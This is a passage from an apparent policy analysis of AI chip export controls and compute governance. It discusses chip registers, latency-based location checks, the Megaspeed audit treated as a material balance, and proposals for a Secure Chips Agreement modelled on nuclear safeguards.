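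Chips also go out of date quickly, whereas Iran learned a great deal from centrifuges that Pakistan had discarded. A company that wants to stay at the front of AI development has to keep buying new chips, so a refusal to supply them hurts it again with each generation. But developers also find ways to get the same results from less computing power (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*), so old chips stay useful for longer than their speed alone suggests.

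When customers use chips remotely, only the data centre's operator can report who they are. The US rule of November 2026 requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, according to CyberScoop.

### The chip register

Belfield's proposal begins with a register, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and enters it in the register.
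2. Every seller and reseller reports each transfer, so the register always names the current owner.
3. The owner reports where the chip is, and reports again if it moves, breaks or goes for scrap.
4. Auditors pick chips at random and check that they are where the register places them.

Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells 600 chips to an operator in Malaysia and 400 to one in Thailand, and auditors later find only 350 in Thailand. Under what Belfield calls a chain of custody, the Thai operator is responsible for the missing 50 because it was their last recorded holder. This gives sellers a reason to look into their customers, because a seller stays responsible until a real buyer has taken over, whether or not it knew of a planned diversion.

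Because every report would cite the same chip identities, a register should avoid most of the innocent transfer discrepancies that make chemical trade reports hard to use. It would also extend a duty that some operators already have. Foreign data centres that the United States has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

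Auditors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If one chip in 100 is missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US government could ask an owner to deliver a chip, chosen at random by its serial number, to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Operators already replace faulty chips, about nine in every 2,000 a year in one study, so a few requests would add little work. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and host governments may not like American officials telling local companies to bring in chips.

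Sampling cannot fix two weaknesses of a register. Someone may attach a false identity to a chip, so auditors would sometimes have to switch a chip on and make it prove its identity with its key. And a chip that a factory never registered would not be in the sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that international staff watch the factories and thoroughly test about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, they would have a 63 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. But the country with the factory would have to let them in.

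### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the message and reply together covered at most 800 km, so the chip is within 400 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer does not prove that the chip has moved, because a busy network also causes delays, so a failed check is only a reason to investigate further.

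Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to write and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run, a small fraction of the export-control bureau's budget request. A rough version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing a version that relies on servers it runs. Whoever controls the servers can falsify the results, so a government that distrusts Nvidia or Washington would want its own servers. Scher and Thiergart add that the chip must protect its secret key better than current designs do, since anyone who obtained the key could give false answers.

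The checks work only after an operator has installed the chip and connected it to a network. The table lists Avellar and Grunewald's ratings and shows whether each method could find chips in storage, which mattered in the Megaspeed case.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Could it find chips in a warehouse? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of shipping documents | Low | On paper only |
| Live video inspection | Medium | Yes, if auditors know about the warehouse |
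| Visit by inspectors | High | Yes, if they know about the warehouse |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Yes |
| Timed signals | High | No |

Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods, with timed signals running continuously and inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. They cite the IAEA's failure in Iraq as a warning against relying on inspections of declared sites.

### The Megaspeed audit as a material balance

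In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited the chips of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Grunewald gives the figures, which can be tested with the formula that nuclear inspectors use.

| Entry | Chips | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, start of 2023 | 0 | Assumed |
| Receipts, 2023 to November 2025 | 136,000 | Press reports of imports |
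| Shipments out | 0 | Assumed, as no figure is public |
| Closing stock | 86,000 | Nvidia's audit |
| **Unaccounted for** | **50,000** | |

The missing 50,000 chips are 37 per cent of receipts. At a plutonium plant, where some material sticks to the inside of pipes, a statistician would first check whether measurement error could explain such a gap. It cannot explain this one, because chips are not lost in that way. Either the chips were at places the auditors had not visited, or they had left the company, or the import figure was wrong.

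Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were in the warehouses. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia's statement is right, almost no chips are unaccounted for, and the 50,000-chip discrepancy was a failure of record-keeping.

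Even a small remainder could matter. The November 2026 limit on computing power for Chinese customers is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips in one data centre. That is about 0.6 per cent of Megaspeed's imports, assuming its chips were about as powerful as the H200. If "substantially" meant 99 per cent, the other 1,360 chips would be well above the limit. Nobody has shown that any are missing, but an inspector would want a number in place of "substantially".

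The number of chips Megaspeed received is also uncertain. Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found $787 million worth of later imports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier purchases, about $34,000 a chip, that would be roughly 23,000 chips. The 136,000 may already include some of them. Resellers may also keep delivering chips after Nvidia stops selling.

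Nvidia was also checking its own customer. In December 2026 it told American regulators that it had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting (Dina 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). Its board is investigating possible breaches of export controls, and whether Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive broke the law or company policy. This does not show that the count was wrong, but nuclear safeguards do not rely on the seller to count the buyer's stock, and there is no good reason for chip controls to do so.

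Regular declarations by Megaspeed would have listed the extra warehouses, so auditors could have visited them the first time. Auditors could also have compared the list of sites with other records. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited reported that they did not have Megaspeed's servers, a contradiction that only press reports revealed. Quarterly figures would have shown when a gap opened.

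Electricity would have provided another check. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, running all 136,000 chips would take about 170 megawatts. According to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), one of Megaspeed's leases in Malaysia was for 18 megawatts. That is enough for about 14,000 chips. With a declared list of sites, an analyst could have added up the leases and calculated how many chips the company could run. New chips may sit in storage until space is available, but a rental company loses money on every chip it leaves there, so a large idle stock would have justified asking why.

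The governments involved would also have had an answer ready. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). The ministry denied clearing the company and described its earlier visits to the data centres as routine (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). That month Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). The census is in effect a buyer's declaration, made by the buyer's own paid lawyers about three years after the first imports.

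Asking the company to produce randomly chosen chips would have been quicker. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips were really missing, a request for ten would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If all the chips were in warehouses, the company could have produced the ten within two days and largely cleared its name.

Declarations would not have caught everything. A dishonest buyer can declare chips it no longer has and show inspectors substitutes, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Even a perfect count of chips would have missed Megaspeed's main service to its Chinese customers, renting them computing power. This was generally legal at the time, so declaring it honestly would have revealed no offence.

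Declarations could not have stopped a sale either. That takes a refusal, which came late. Megaspeed had already imported at least 136,000 chips when the United States put it and six other companies on its Entity List, which requires a licence to supply them with any controlled American goods. In the listing rule, the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A criminal investigation is under way, according to Haslam's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (2026). With a reliable count, Washington could have decided a year earlier whether to cut the company off.

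### Supply only to states under inspection

The older institutions did best when suppliers made sales conditional on declarations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did this by requiring full-scope safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention did it by banning sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and the Iran procurement channel did it for a single buyer. These conditions give buyers a reason to let inspectors in and let sellers learn what happens after delivery.

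It is hard to say how many states the condition persuaded, because most joined the treaties for other reasons. The clearest case is India, which put its civil plants under safeguards to regain nuclear trade.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement on the same pattern. An international AI agency would set standards for how governments oversee the training of the largest AI models, and would check that governments meet them. The states that make advanced chips would sell large quantities only to states that pass. A state that fell short would lose access to new chips until it complied, and its existing chips would soon be out of date. In 2024 this needed the consent of only a few governments, since the key companies were in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects other states to join to keep their access to chips and to prevent any country from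 becoming a "compute haven" where developers escape regulation.

The condition is broader than the nuclear one. IAEA inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material, while Belfield's agency would have to judge how well a government regulates AI, which is much more open to dispute. A condition covering only who owns the chips, where they are and who rents them would be less ambitious, but inspectors could verify compliance.

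### When the buyer makes its own chips

Suppliers can get a state to accept inspections in exchange for chips only if it needs those chips enough. As an invented example, suppose that access to foreign chips is worth $100 billion a year to a state, and that it would pay $40 billion to avoid the secrets and independence it would lose to inspections. If it has no other source of chips, it accepts inspections. If it can make or smuggle $30 billion worth, lawful supply adds only $70 billion, but it still accepts. Once it can get more than $60 billion worth elsewhere, it refuses. Smuggled and home-made chips therefore weaken the suppliers' leverage in the same way.

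China has smuggled and rented chips as well as chips of its own. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion small and Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away. Both judgements look weaker now, given Grunewald's estimate of smuggled and rented chips and the fact that Chinese-made chips now lead their home market. China is therefore unlikely to open its data centres to foreign inspectors in return for Nvidia's chips.

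A partial bargain might resemble India's deal, which kept its military plants out of inspection. China could declare the data centres that use imported chips and leave out those that use its own. The objection to India's imported fuel would apply here too, because imported chips in civil data centres would free Chinese chips for military work. India also needed foreign uranium, whereas Beijing appears to want to depend less on foreign chips.

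The condition looks much stronger for countries through which chips reach China. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia want data centres but have no advanced AI chips of their own. Washington could offer easier licensing to whichever of these governments keep a chip register and admit auditors. Good records would make smuggling harder and show who was renting the chips, which would reduce what China could obtain without accepting any condition.

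China itself would need an incentive other than supply to make declarations. Washington and Beijing might each open their data centres to see the other's, as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits and checks on their missiles. Such a deal would have to cover Chinese factories as well as imports, and would require far more political trust than either government now shows.

### Export controls alone

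Export controls can work now because so few companies make the best chips, and one government can tighten the controls in weeks without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if strong controls and good protection of AI models preserved the American lead, the US government could regulate the most advanced AI development through domestic law, at least for a while. They also note that controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so a later agreement would need to include fewer governments.

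Megaspeed illustrates the main objection, because officials could refuse the next sale but could not say where the chips from earlier sales were. The controls also depend on one government's resolve, and they push China to build its own industry, which will make every later refusal less effective.

### A universal register

A universal register would bind every state with advanced chips, including the United States, so it would avoid the complaint made about the supplier groups, that a few sellers make rules for everyone else. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global register as part of a system for halting dangerous AI training, and they list the IAEA and the OPCW among the institutions it could be modelled on. Because few companies make these chips, auditors could also run a check that nuclear inspectors have never had. They could add up every chip the factories had shipped, subtract those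 scrapped, and compare the result with what all states declared.

That sum depends on the factories' reports, and China would have to supply its share of them. A register would also begin with millions of chips already in use, some of them smuggled, so the first declarations would be its weakest point, as North Korea's was in 1992. Companies would worry that rivals could learn how much computing power they have. Belfield notes that the IAEA's standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after the agency's founding, and a chip sold at the start of talks that long would be obsolete before they ended. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the political will may not exist.

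### Both together

Combining supplier controls with declarations would mean that chip-making states sell large quantities only to countries that keep a register and admit auditors. This is the best-supported choice for countries that import all their advanced chips, because it gives them a reason to declare and gives licensing officers the end-of-period chip inventories they now lack. It could also begin with a few supplier governments and grow, as the nuclear system did.

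Belfield acknowledges that such a system would divide states into those that may have a powerful technology and those that may not, an old complaint against the NPT. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. The complaint would be harder to answer if Washington required inspections of Malaysian data centres but exempted American ones. Exceptions are another danger. Nuclear suppliers made one for India after 34 years, and wealthy customers would press for exceptions to a chip agreement too.

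A Chinese company selling good AI chips abroad without conditions would do the most to undermine inspections, since a government that disliked them could buy from that company instead. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would let it license some of these sales, so it could require inspections too. It would have little reason to do so unless it wanted something in return, such as a view of American data centres.
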